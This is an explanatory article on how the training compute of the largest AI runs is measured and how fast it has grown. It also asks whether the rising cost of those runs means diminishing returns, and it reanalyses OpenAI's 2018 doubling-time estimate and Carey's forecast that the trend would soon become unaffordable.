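# How fast the compute of the largest AI training runs is growing, and whether its rising cost means diminishing returns

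## How training compute, its cost and its returns are measured

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest models, it has grown exponentially since about 2012. The AI company OpenAI, in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, put the doubling time at 3.4 months. The research group Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI* (November 2026), puts it at 5.2 months for leading language models since 2020. Critics object that nobody can pay for this growth for long, and that progress requiring so much more computation every year is a poor return. Both objections depend a good deal on whether one counts operations or dollars, and a single training run or a company's whole budget.

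### Training runs and their units

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of parameters, which start at random values that produce useless output. A training run feeds the network batches of examples. For each example, the network computes an output (the forward pass). A second calculation, the backward pass, works back through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would change the error, and the software adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. In pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, the examples are passages of text and the network predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one.

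Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One addition or one multiplication is one FLOP. FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, is a speed, the number of operations per second. OpenAI preferred a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP (roughly 10^20). OpenAI compared it to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In the same passage, OpenAI explained that it counted each addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of numerical precision. Chips perform low-precision arithmetic faster than high-precision arithmetic, so some of the growth in FLOP since 2012 is growth in faster, lower-precision operations.

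### Two ways to estimate a run

Developers seldom publish their training compute, and outsiders have to reconstruct it. One way is to count the operations that the network's design implies. For language models a short rule does most of the work:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the factor of six. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four more, for a total of six. It takes twice as many as the forward pass because at every layer it computes both how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input, which is used in the calculation for the preceding layer.

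Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared this with a detailed calculation that includes the extra computation needed for long texts. The result was 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rule's estimate was only about 6 per cent too low.

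The rule gives badly wrong estimates if the wrong number of parameters is used. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network, so only the parameters active for each token should be counted. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that tabulates the compute of open models, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. For its 17 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and about thirty times as much with the total.

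The other way starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models, and OpenAI usually assumed 33 per cent for graphics processors. OpenAI's example was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At 33 per cent utilisation, that comes to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, close to the 0.0054 OpenAI got by counting the operations directly.

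The same check works on Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips with a peak near 10^15 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, they would need some 67 days for 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and two to four months is the usual length of such a run according to Erben and colleagues. (That is also about 75 million times AlexNet's compute.)

Across 23 estimates for which developers had disclosed enough to use both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The error grows where developers disclose little. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 90 per cent confidence bands of a factor of 3 either way for its best entries, 10 for middling ones and 31 for speculative ones, which include GPT-4. At a doubling time of 5.2 months, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth. Errors of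 that size matter little for a trend over a decade, though they matter a lot when ranking two rival models.

When a developer doesn't disclose even the hardware it used, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from the model's test scores. It warns that studies of how scores depend on compute should exclude these estimates, because the reasoning would be circular.

### Doubling times and yearly factors

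A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. Over several years, modest-looking differences in T become enormous:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 205,000× |
| 5.2 months | 5× | about 3,000× |
| 6 months | 4× | about 1,000× |
| 10 months | 2.3× | 64× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 5.7× |

OpenAI estimates that the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every two years before 2012, which is close to the pace in the bottom row. Some authors prefer to express growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so 5× a year becomes about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

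### From operations to dollars

The cost of a run is the number of operations divided by the number that a dollar buys, which is the price-performance of the hardware. It follows that

growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance

Suppose a training run costs $10 million and its successor a year later uses five times as many operations. By Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023, a dollar buys 1.49 times as many operations each year, so the successor costs $10 million × 5 ÷ 1.49, or about $34 million. That is growth of 3.4× a year, close to the 3.5× that Epoch AI reports for training costs. The two may differ because the growth rate for compute is measured from 2020 and the rate for chips only from 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older and slower Epoch AI estimate for chips, 1.3× a year, which would make cost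 grow 3.8× a year. With either estimate, better chips account for at most a quarter of the doublings in compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of a run by dividing its FLOP by the FLOP one chip achieves in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at 40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, this gives 27 million chip-hours and a cost of about $53 million. A company that owns its chips would instead use the amortised cost, which is the share of the chips' purchase price charged to that run, usually with energy added. The purchase price of the whole cluster is much larger, because the same chips go on to do other work.

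All these figures concern the final run, the one that produces the released model. Before it, a company also pays for smaller experiments, for generating artificial training data, and for models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Final runs' share of operations probably differs from their share of spending, since experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully prepared final run does. Final runs seem to take a minority of computing outside companies too. The team behind the open Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) logged about 2 million chip-hours in its main training runs, out of 9 million that the project received.

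AI companies pay for computing to serve customers as well as to do research. Anthropic's computing cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion of that, and the outlet estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.93 billion.

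A company's total spending on compute doesn't always rise or fall with the size of its largest training run. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more in total, including experiments. The amount that matters for whether AI companies can afford their computing may therefore differ tenfold from the cost of the largest run.

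### What "diminishing returns" can mean

Returns diminish when each additional unit of input yields less improvement than the one before. For AI training, the unit can be an operation, a dollar or a doubling of compute, and people who refer to "diminishing returns" often don't specify which.

Suppose a model's score is zero at one unit of training compute and rises by 10 points each time compute doubles, so score = 10 × log2(compute).

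| Compute (units) | Score | Gain from the latest doubling | Gain per extra unit in that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 30 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 60 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 10 | 0.02 |

On a curve where each doubling of training compute brings the same improvement, the improvement per extra operation still falls to about one five-hundredth of its initial value. Critics and enthusiasts can therefore cite the same curve as evidence for or against diminishing returns, depending on which measure they choose.

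Improvement per dollar also depends on the price of computing, which the curve leaves out. Suppose the price of a unit fell 32-fold over these ten doublings. The last 512 units would then cost as much as 16 units did at the beginning, so improvement per dollar would have fallen 16-fold, while improvement per operation fell 512-fold. If the price had halved with every doubling, improvement per dollar wouldn't have fallen at all.

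If performance rises with the logarithm of compute and compute doubles at regular intervals, performance improves by the same amount each year. Steady yearly progress is therefore compatible with steeply falling returns per operation, but it lasts only as long as compute keeps doubling at that rate.

Real curves are less regular than this toy curve. In fitted scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its training compute, each doubling of compute typically removes a fixed fraction of the error that training can still remove. Scores on a test with a maximum of 100 must also level off near the top, even if the model keeps improving. The term "diminishing returns" is also used more loosely. The blog note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* observes that returns to scaling have always diminished, and that people who announce diminishing returns usually mean that new models do worse than the known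 scaling laws predict. The toy curve would not be evidence for that claim, because it follows its trend exactly.

### Efficiency and reinforcement learning

The toy curve also leaves out improvements in training methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and better network designs, training procedures and data all improve it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures the gain both as the fall in compute needed for a given capability and as the rise in capability at a given compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Multiplying training compute by the accumulated gain gives effective compute, the amount that the older methods would have needed for the same result. With training compute growing 5× a year, effective compute would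 grow 10× to 30× a year. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, treats diminishing returns as a need for time, power and hardware that grows with each improvement and stays manageable only while efficiency keeps doubling.

Data efficiency, as distinct from compute efficiency, is how few examples, games or attempts a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that goes over each example ten times may learn from fewer examples and still perform more operations in total. In pre-training, people have already written most of the text, and the run's compute doesn't include the effort of writing it.

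In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system learns from its own attempts at a game or problem. It receives a reward that depends on the outcome (a win, a correct answer, a program that passes its tests), and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. For a language model, one complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. The attempts are the training data, and generating them takes compute. Erben and colleagues would include this in training compute whenever the data depend on the current state of the model, as in games that a system plays against itself. Each operation can also cost more. Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, because generating text keeps chips less busy than learning from it. So if a system needs only half as many attempts to reach the same skill, and does no more work on each, it saves the compute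 needed both to generate the other half and to learn from them.

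## The 2018 estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time

The 3.4-month estimate comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published on 16 May 2018. They estimated the training compute of 15 AI systems, plotted it against time on a logarithmic scale and fitted a straight line. On such a scale, growth with a constant doubling time follows a straight line. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in October 2017.

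OpenAI at first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day later, has the original wording. It also copied the chart's caption, which gave the line of best fit a doubling time of 3.43 months. OpenAI later corrected its text to the rounded figure of 3.4. OpenAI also changed its comparison with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It lengthened the assumed doubling time from 18 months to two years, which reduced the growth Moore's law would have produced since 2012 from 12-fold to 7-fold. The correction to the doubling time of training compute raises its yearly growth factor only from 10.8 to 11.5.

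### The fifteen systems

OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information for an estimate. Eight of the 15 were for image recognition, two for translation, one for speech and four for games. For each, OpenAI counted the compute used to train a single model. It considered this a better guide to how powerful the best models were than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the largest data centre. Where developers had combined the answers of several trained networks, OpenAI counted the compute for only one network.

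AlexNet's developers had published enough for Amodei and Hernandez to estimate its compute in two ways. The first counts operations. AlexNet's training set held 1.2 million images, and training went through all of them 90 times. A forward pass on one image takes about 0.75 billion steps of one multiplication and one addition each, and the factor of six (2 × 3) arises as in the rule for language models:

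1.2 × 10^6 images × 90 passes × 0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI's own total is slightly lower, 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because it rounded the inputs for publication.

The second estimate, based on how long the two graphics cards ran, was 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The only real guess was the utilisation of 33 per cent, and the two estimates would agree exactly at 31 per cent.

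For five of the systems, OpenAI published both calculations, with these results in petaflop/s-days:

| System | Task | Counting operations | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Designing image classifiers | 22 | 31 |

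The largest gap is a factor of 1.4, within the factor of 2 to 3 that OpenAI aimed for. In most cases, OpenAI had also confirmed its figures with the researchers who built the systems.

Some of the other estimates are much shakier. For Google's neural translation system, the published details described a smaller research version, which comes to about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI knew that the production version had learned from 100 to 1,000 times as much data but had gone through it once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days. One of the highest points on the chart therefore depends mostly on an assumed multiplier, although either end of the assumed range would change the estimate by a factor of only about 3. The published examples don't include AlphaGo Zero, the system at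 the top of the 300,000-fold rise.

### Checking the headline

A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings, since 2^18.2 ≈ 300,000. At 3.4 months each, they take 62 months. AlexNet's results date from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero's from October 2017, 61 months later, so the rise and the doubling time are consistent. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is between 320,000 and 340,000 times AlexNet's, depending on which of the two AlexNet estimates one uses.

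This checks only the arithmetic, because all the numbers come from the same analysis. A factor of 3 is about 1.6 doublings, so if OpenAI's estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute were three times too high, the doubling time between the two systems would be 3.7 months, and if it were three times too low, 3.1 months. Because the rise in compute is so large, errors in individual estimates hardly change the doubling time, while the choice of systems can change it much more.

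### More chips and more money

OpenAI divided the history into four periods, according to the hardware that researchers could put to use:

| Period | Typical hardware for a large run | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Seldom any graphics processors | Below the later results |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1 to 8 graphics processors at 1–2 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 graphics processors at 5–10 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.1 to 10 |
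| 2016 to 2017 | More processors in parallel, specialised AI chips, faster connections | Up to 1,860 (AlphaGo Zero) |

The difficulty of dividing work among many chips held back the training runs of 2014 to 2016. In data parallelism, the usual method, each chip processes part of a batch of examples, and the chips then pool their results to adjust the network. Keeping more chips busy requires a larger batch, and beyond some size the extra examples improve each adjustment very little. Additional chips therefore brought diminishing returns, and larger runs weren't worth much.

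From 2016, researchers found several ways around this. They learned to train with far larger batches. In architecture search, a program tries out thousands of network designs (12,800 in OpenAI's worked example), and because each candidate trains separately, the work spreads easily over many machines. Expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, alternates between searching for good moves and training a network to imitate what the search finds, and many machines can search at once. Google had also begun using its own AI chips, called TPUs.

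Better chips contributed to the growth throughout, but OpenAI thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Its own figures support this. Xception, a Google image classifier from 2016, trained for 30 days on 60 processors, each with a peak of 8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. OpenAI put the total at 5.0 petaflop/s-days, nearly 900 times AlexNet's compute. Xception used 30 times as many processors as AlexNet for about 5.5 times as long, and each processor was 5.4 times as fast. Faster processors therefore account for only about a quarter of the doublings between the two systems.

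### The extension back to 1959

In November 2019 OpenAI added about ten older systems to its analysis, starting with the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) credits this addendum to Girish Sastry and colleagues. The addendum puts the doubling time at about two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly the pace of Moore's law, and at 3.4 months in the modern era that followed. The estimates for the older systems are cruder, because many early papers left out details of their computers and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

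OpenAI attributed the slow growth of the first era to limits on both how much compute researchers could use and how much they were willing to spend, though it thought the data too thin for a strong conclusion. It also saw no sign of the "AI winters", the periods when funding and interest collapsed, and inferred that they had little effect on training compute. But its chart has no systems between the perceptron and NETtalk, a 1980s program that learned to pronounce English, so it could hardly have shown an effect of the 1970s winter.

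The addendum also did not add newer systems to the modern era. Karen Hao, reporting on it for MIT Technology Review in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times* (2019), pointed out that the chart lacked Google's language model BERT, OpenAI's own GPT-2 and DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar. The newest system on it was from 2017. Readers could easily miss this. Hao herself described the 300,000-fold increase as taking place over the last seven years, but doubling every 3.4 months for seven years would have produced an increase of about 27 million-fold.

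### Weak points in the trend line

Fifteen systems is a small sample for estimating a trend, and OpenAI chose them partly because they were famous. Each system was also supposed to have used a lot of compute for its time, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have applied this condition strictly. DQN, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games, used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 1/200 of what AlexNet had used the year before. Including such a low point near the start of the period makes the fitted line steeper.

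OpenAI left some important results that had needed little compute out of the trend and listed them separately. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design on which today's language models are based. OpenAI put its training compute at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero's. Leaving it out was reasonable in an analysis of the largest runs, but it means the trend does not show how much compute an important advance required.

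The trend also mixes fields. It begins with image classifiers trained on one or two graphics cards and ends with a game-playing program that generated its own training data by playing against itself, so DeepMind could use about as much compute as it chose. Training compute for image classifiers alone grew more slowly, doubling about every five months from AlexNet to Xception, by OpenAI's own estimates. That figure compares only two systems, so it is no better as a trend, but it shows how much the doubling time depends on which system is the endpoint. Sevilla and colleagues later used about a hundred systems from 2010 to 2022 and found a doubling time of around six months. They attributed the 3.4-month result to a small sample and the assumption of a single trend.

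### What OpenAI concluded, and what it told Congress

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that past trends were not enough to show how long the growth would last or what would happen meanwhile. But they thought that it could last several more years with enough economic incentive, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term.

They had several reasons. Startups were designing chips for AI, and some promised large gains within a year or two. Researchers could combine the new ways of using many chips, multiplying the gains. Companies also used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models, so they already owned or could afford far more chips than anyone had yet used for training.

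However, cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run, and physics would limit the efficiency of each chip. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of the time used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so that absolute limits were "far away". The gap in spending was large, but $5 million doubling every 3.4 months would reach $1 trillion in five years, unless hardware got cheaper in the meantime.

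OpenAI concluded that work on safety and on malicious uses of AI should begin early, since even a reasonable chance of rapid progress justified it. The addendum also suggested more public money for academic research, which was becoming expensive. OpenAI said that within many fields more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, but that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of existing methods. Its chart didn't plot performance, so it couldn't show how much the additional compute had improved it.

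Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, was less guarded when he testified before Congress on 26 June 2018 (transcript in House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). He expected the trend to continue for the next five years on proven hardware technologies alone, without breakthroughs such as quantum or optical computing. He compared the growth so far to extending a phone battery's life from a day to 800 years, and said five more years of growth would extend it to 100 million years.

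The comparison implies a further 125,000-fold increase. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, that would have meant a training run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP by 2023, when the forecast ended. That is about 500 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which was released a year later.

In the written version, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman also expected the trend to continue, but he claimed only that existing technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years. He mentioned more than 45 startups building AI hardware. He also argued that data was becoming less of an obstacle, because developers could use compute to generate it, for example by simulating a robot.

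The milder claim has held up far better. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI study, still put the growth of the largest runs at 4× to 5× a year. The 3.4-month doubling, however, ended almost as soon as Brockman had forecast five more years of it. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov estimated that the compute of the largest run had not doubled between 2018 and 2021. Two weeks after the hearing, Carey had already called the forecast bold because he estimated that private organisations would become unable to pay for the trend within those five years.

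## The 2018 argument that the trend would soon be unaffordable

Ryan Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, accepted OpenAI's trend and asked how long anyone could pay for it to continue. OpenAI had conceded that cost would eventually limit the size of training runs but gave no date. Carey put the limit at 3.5 to 10 years away, depending on who was paying and how fast computing became cheaper. He calculated this from the growth rate of compute, the rate at which its price was falling, the cost of the largest experiment so far, and the most anyone would spend on a single experiment.

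### Where the inputs came from

Carey used OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months. A tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings, so at that pace compute grows tenfold every 11.6 months.

Carey took two figures for the price of computing from AI Impacts and treated them as a range. The faster figure comes from *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compared four long-run datasets and concluded that the amount of computing a dollar buys had grown about tenfold every four years for 25 years. Much of this evidence concerns general-purpose processors, and one dataset was a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts called dubious. The slower figure comes from *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which looked at graphics processors between 2011 and 2017. Launch prices and theoretical peak speeds implied a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years, while measured performance on a commercial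 benchmark implied one every 12 years, the figure Carey used. AI Impacts warned that errors probably remained in its data. It had looked for mistakes mainly when a result seemed unbelievable, so any remaining errors would tend to make the results look plausible.

The range has been reasonably accurate so far. Epoch AI's two later estimates have AI chips improving by a factor of 1.3 and 1.49 a year, or tenfold every 8.8 and 5.8 years respectively.

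The largest experiment was AlphaGo Zero, and Carey estimated its cost in two ways. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that the hardware used to train it cost as much as $35 million, but DeepMind also used the same machines for other projects. Carey adjusted for that and for extra costs such as electricity, and arrived at $10 million to $30 million.

He also considered what the run would have cost at Google's public rental price for its TPU chips, $6.50 an hour. The result was again $35 million, by coincidence. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) reaches the same total and shows the steps. In its 40-day run AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, on machines with four TPUs each. The post assumes 211 moves a game and 0.8 seconds of computation a move. (DeepMind had reported 0.4 seconds for a network with half as many layers.)

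29 × 10^6 games × 211 moves × 0.8 seconds × 4 TPUs ÷ 3,600 ≈ 5.4 × 10^6 TPU-hours

At $6.50 an hour, that is $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's own cost for computing was about a tenth of what it charged the public, which gives about $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million including the preliminary experiments. His working figure was $10 million, where the two ranges meet.

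The rental estimate may be too high. According to Google's announcement, quoted in AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018), the $6.50 price was for a device containing four chips. If DeepMind meant single chips when it reported four TPUs per machine, the run would have cost about $9 million at public prices instead of $35 million.

For companies, Carey set the ceiling at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research and development budget of Amazon ($22.6 billion) or Google ($16.6 billion). This is generous, since reaching it would mean spending the whole budget on one experiment. *On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that AI would have to displace a company's other research, which managers would resist. It also noted that both companies were raising their budgets.

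He set the limit for governments at $200 billion, or 1 per cent of US GDP. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion over three years, nearly 1 per cent of GDP in 1945, and NASA's budget peaked at about 0.5 per cent during the Apollo programme.

### The derivation, with a slip corrected

If compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years, it gains 1 ÷ 0.969 = 1.032 factors of ten a year. A price that falls tenfold every 12 years loses 0.083 factors of ten a year, and one that falls tenfold every 4 years loses 0.25. Cost is compute multiplied by price, so on a logarithmic scale the fall in price comes off the growth in compute:

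- with the slow fall in price, 1.032 − 0.083 = 0.949 factors of ten a year, or tenfold every 1.05 years
- with the fast fall in price, 1.032 − 0.25 = 0.782 factors of ten a year, or tenfold every 1.28 years

Carey's own answers were 1.13 and 1.39 years. In a footnote, he used the number of years per tenfold increase, 0.969, where the formula needs the number of tenfold increases per year. The error barely changes his answers because 0.969 is close to 1, and so is its reciprocal. With a doubling time of six months, the same mistake would have led him to estimate that cost grows tenfold every 0.6 years instead of every 1.9.

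A rise from $10 million to the ceiling is 3.3 tenfold increases if the ceiling is $20 billion, and 4.3 if it is $200 billion.

| | Carey's figures | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Time for cost to grow tenfold | 1.13 to 1.39 years | 1.05 to 1.28 years |
| Company ceiling, $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| Government ceiling, $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |
| Government ceiling, with hardware 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2 to 10.2 years | 7.7 to 9.3 years |

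With the correction, the trend would reach every ceiling slightly sooner, which slightly strengthens Carey's conclusion. With OpenAI's revised doubling time of 3.4 months, it would reach the company and government ceilings another one to three months sooner.

Carey didn't specify a starting date. *On AI and Compute* counted from AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017, which is more consistent because Carey estimated the cost of that run. According to the post, companies had about two and a half years left in March 2019 before they reached their ceiling. Counted from the same starting date, the corrected figures put the ceiling for companies between spring 2021 and the start of 2022, and the ceiling for the US government between spring 2022 and spring 2023.

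This is hard to reconcile with Brockman's forecast that the trend would continue for five more years. With Carey's inputs, a run on the trend line in June 2023 would have cost between $270 billion and $2.4 trillion. To bring that cost down to $20 billion, the hardware startups Brockman was counting on would have had to make computing 14 to 120 times cheaper, on top of the improvement Carey had already assumed.

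### Why the ceiling matters less than the growth rate

The whole calculation fits in one line:

years left = log10(ceiling ÷ present cost) ÷ (growth of compute − fall in price)

Both rates are in factors of ten a year. The ceiling is inside a logarithm, so raising it tenfold adds 1 to the top of the fraction, whether it starts at $20 billion or $200 billion. At the 2018 rate, that extends the trend by 1.05 to 1.28 years. US spending on nuclear weapons after the Second World War reached about 4.5 per cent of GDP, by Carey's figures. A government willing to spend that share on one training run could have followed the trend for only eight to ten months longer than one that stopped at 1 per cent. After 6.6 to 8.1 years, a training run would have cost more than the entire US GDP of about $20 trillion.

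The starting cost is inside the same logarithm, so errors in it matter just as little. If AlphaGo Zero cost $3 million, training costs reach the ceilings six to eight months later. If the run is charged for the full $35 million of hardware, they reach them seven or eight months earlier. *On AI and Compute* similarly estimated that a run 100 times the size of AlphaGo Zero in late 2019 would cost about $700 million if other projects shared the hardware and $2 billion to $3 billion if they didn't.

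Special hardware helps in the same limited way. Carey considered chips that would make computing 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the normal improvement. The faster of his two price trends would take about 12 years to deliver a gain that large, but the growth in compute would have used it up in 3.2 to 3.8 years (3.4 to 4.2 by Carey's own count).

The calculation, however, divides everything else by the growth rate. In the next table, only the doubling time of compute changes. The price of computing still falls at Carey's two rates.

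| Doubling time of compute | Cost grows tenfold every | Years to $20 billion | Years to $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 1.05 to 1.28 years | 3.5 to 4.2 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| 6 months | 1.9 to 2.8 years | 6.4 to 9.4 | 8.3 to 12 |
| 12 months | 4.6 to 20 years | 15 to 65 | 20 to 84 |

Lengthening the doubling time from 3.5 to 6 months roughly doubles the time left before training reaches the company ceiling. No plausible change to the ceiling itself could add as much time. Slower growth also makes chip prices matter far more. At a doubling time of 12 months, the choice between Carey's two price trends changes the date when training reaches the company ceiling by half a century. At 24 months, roughly the pace before 2012, chip prices on the faster trend fall more quickly than compute grows, so the largest run gets cheaper every year.

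Carey's forecast therefore depends mostly on the doubling time he took from OpenAI, which came from a line fitted to 15 systems. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* later advised caution about such extrapolations, even though it considered growth rates in cost more reliable than any single estimate of a run's cost. This uncertainty is awkward for Carey's critics, because if the true doubling time was longer, his dates were too early, but the trend he said would become unaffordable was also wrong.

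### Would demand make chips cheaper?

A commenter on *On AI and Compute* objected to the assumption that AI companies' spending doesn't affect the price of computing. If a new use for processors attracted buyers with a lot of money, manufacturers would build more chip factories. This would increase the total amount of computing, even if each chip had no more transistors than before. The chips wouldn't have to become more expensive, since unit costs in manufacturing usually fall as cumulative production rises.

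The post's author conceded part of this. Carey's price trends described chips in general, and specialised AI chips would probably improve faster for a while, because designers hadn't yet made the easy gains. The author still worried that AI companies would have to pay to develop these chips themselves, whereas buyers of personal computers had got better processors without funding the research. But established chip makers were entering the market in force, so the author was unsure about this too and acknowledged that the post may have underestimated future gains.

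The objection's point about the price of chips affects Carey's dates, but its point about quantity does not, because he already assumed that a buyer could get any number of chips at the going price. More factories are needed just to make that assumption true.

As an illustration, if each doubling of production made computing 20 per cent cheaper, and production doubled every 3.5 months in step with the largest runs, the price would fall tenfold every three years. That is faster than either of Carey's trends, and companies would reach $20 billion after 4.7 years instead of 4.2. To keep the cost of the largest run constant, the price would have to fall tenfold every 0.97 years, and none of the datasets AI Impacts collected contains a sustained fall anywhere near that fast.

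Factories also take time to pay for themselves. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a later essay, points out that if companies spent $2 trillion a year on AI, suppliers would need to be able to produce that much equipment, including copper wire, turbines and transformers as well as chips. At usual margins, the suppliers' new factories are worth building only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Suppliers are therefore unlikely to build them for a boom that everyone expects to end in five years, though they might for a slower, longer one.

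The objection therefore weakens Carey's price assumptions more than his conclusion. It would matter more if compute were doubling every year, because a modest change in the price trend could then move the date of the limit by decades.

### What happens at the limit

Carey described his dates as upper bounds. He said the trend could end earlier, suddenly or gradually, if AI turned out to be less profitable than its developers hoped. He thought it could last much more than a decade only if the economy grew tenfold or more every year, perhaps because of some extremely powerful AI. That slightly overstates the growth required, because computing gets cheaper in the meantime. Output would have to grow six- to ninefold a year for the cost of the largest run to remain a constant share of the economy. No economy has ever grown nearly that fast, so the correction hardly makes the trend more likely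 to last.

Once spending reached its ceiling and stayed there, the compute used in the largest run would still grow as fast as chips improved. At Carey's two rates, that means growth by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 a year instead of 10. Carey himself expected growth to continue slowly in this way.

Spending could also rise more slowly from the beginning. A budget that starts at $10 million and doubles every year reaches $20 billion in 11 years. By then, on Carey's price trends, each dollar buys 8 to 550 times as much computing as at the start, so the final run is at least 16,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero. A company that follows the 2018 trend reaches $20 billion in about four years, but its final run is only 3,900 to 23,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero because it buys its chips earlier, at higher prices. Although these ranges overlap, the slower route always ends with the larger run when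 both routes follow the same price trend.

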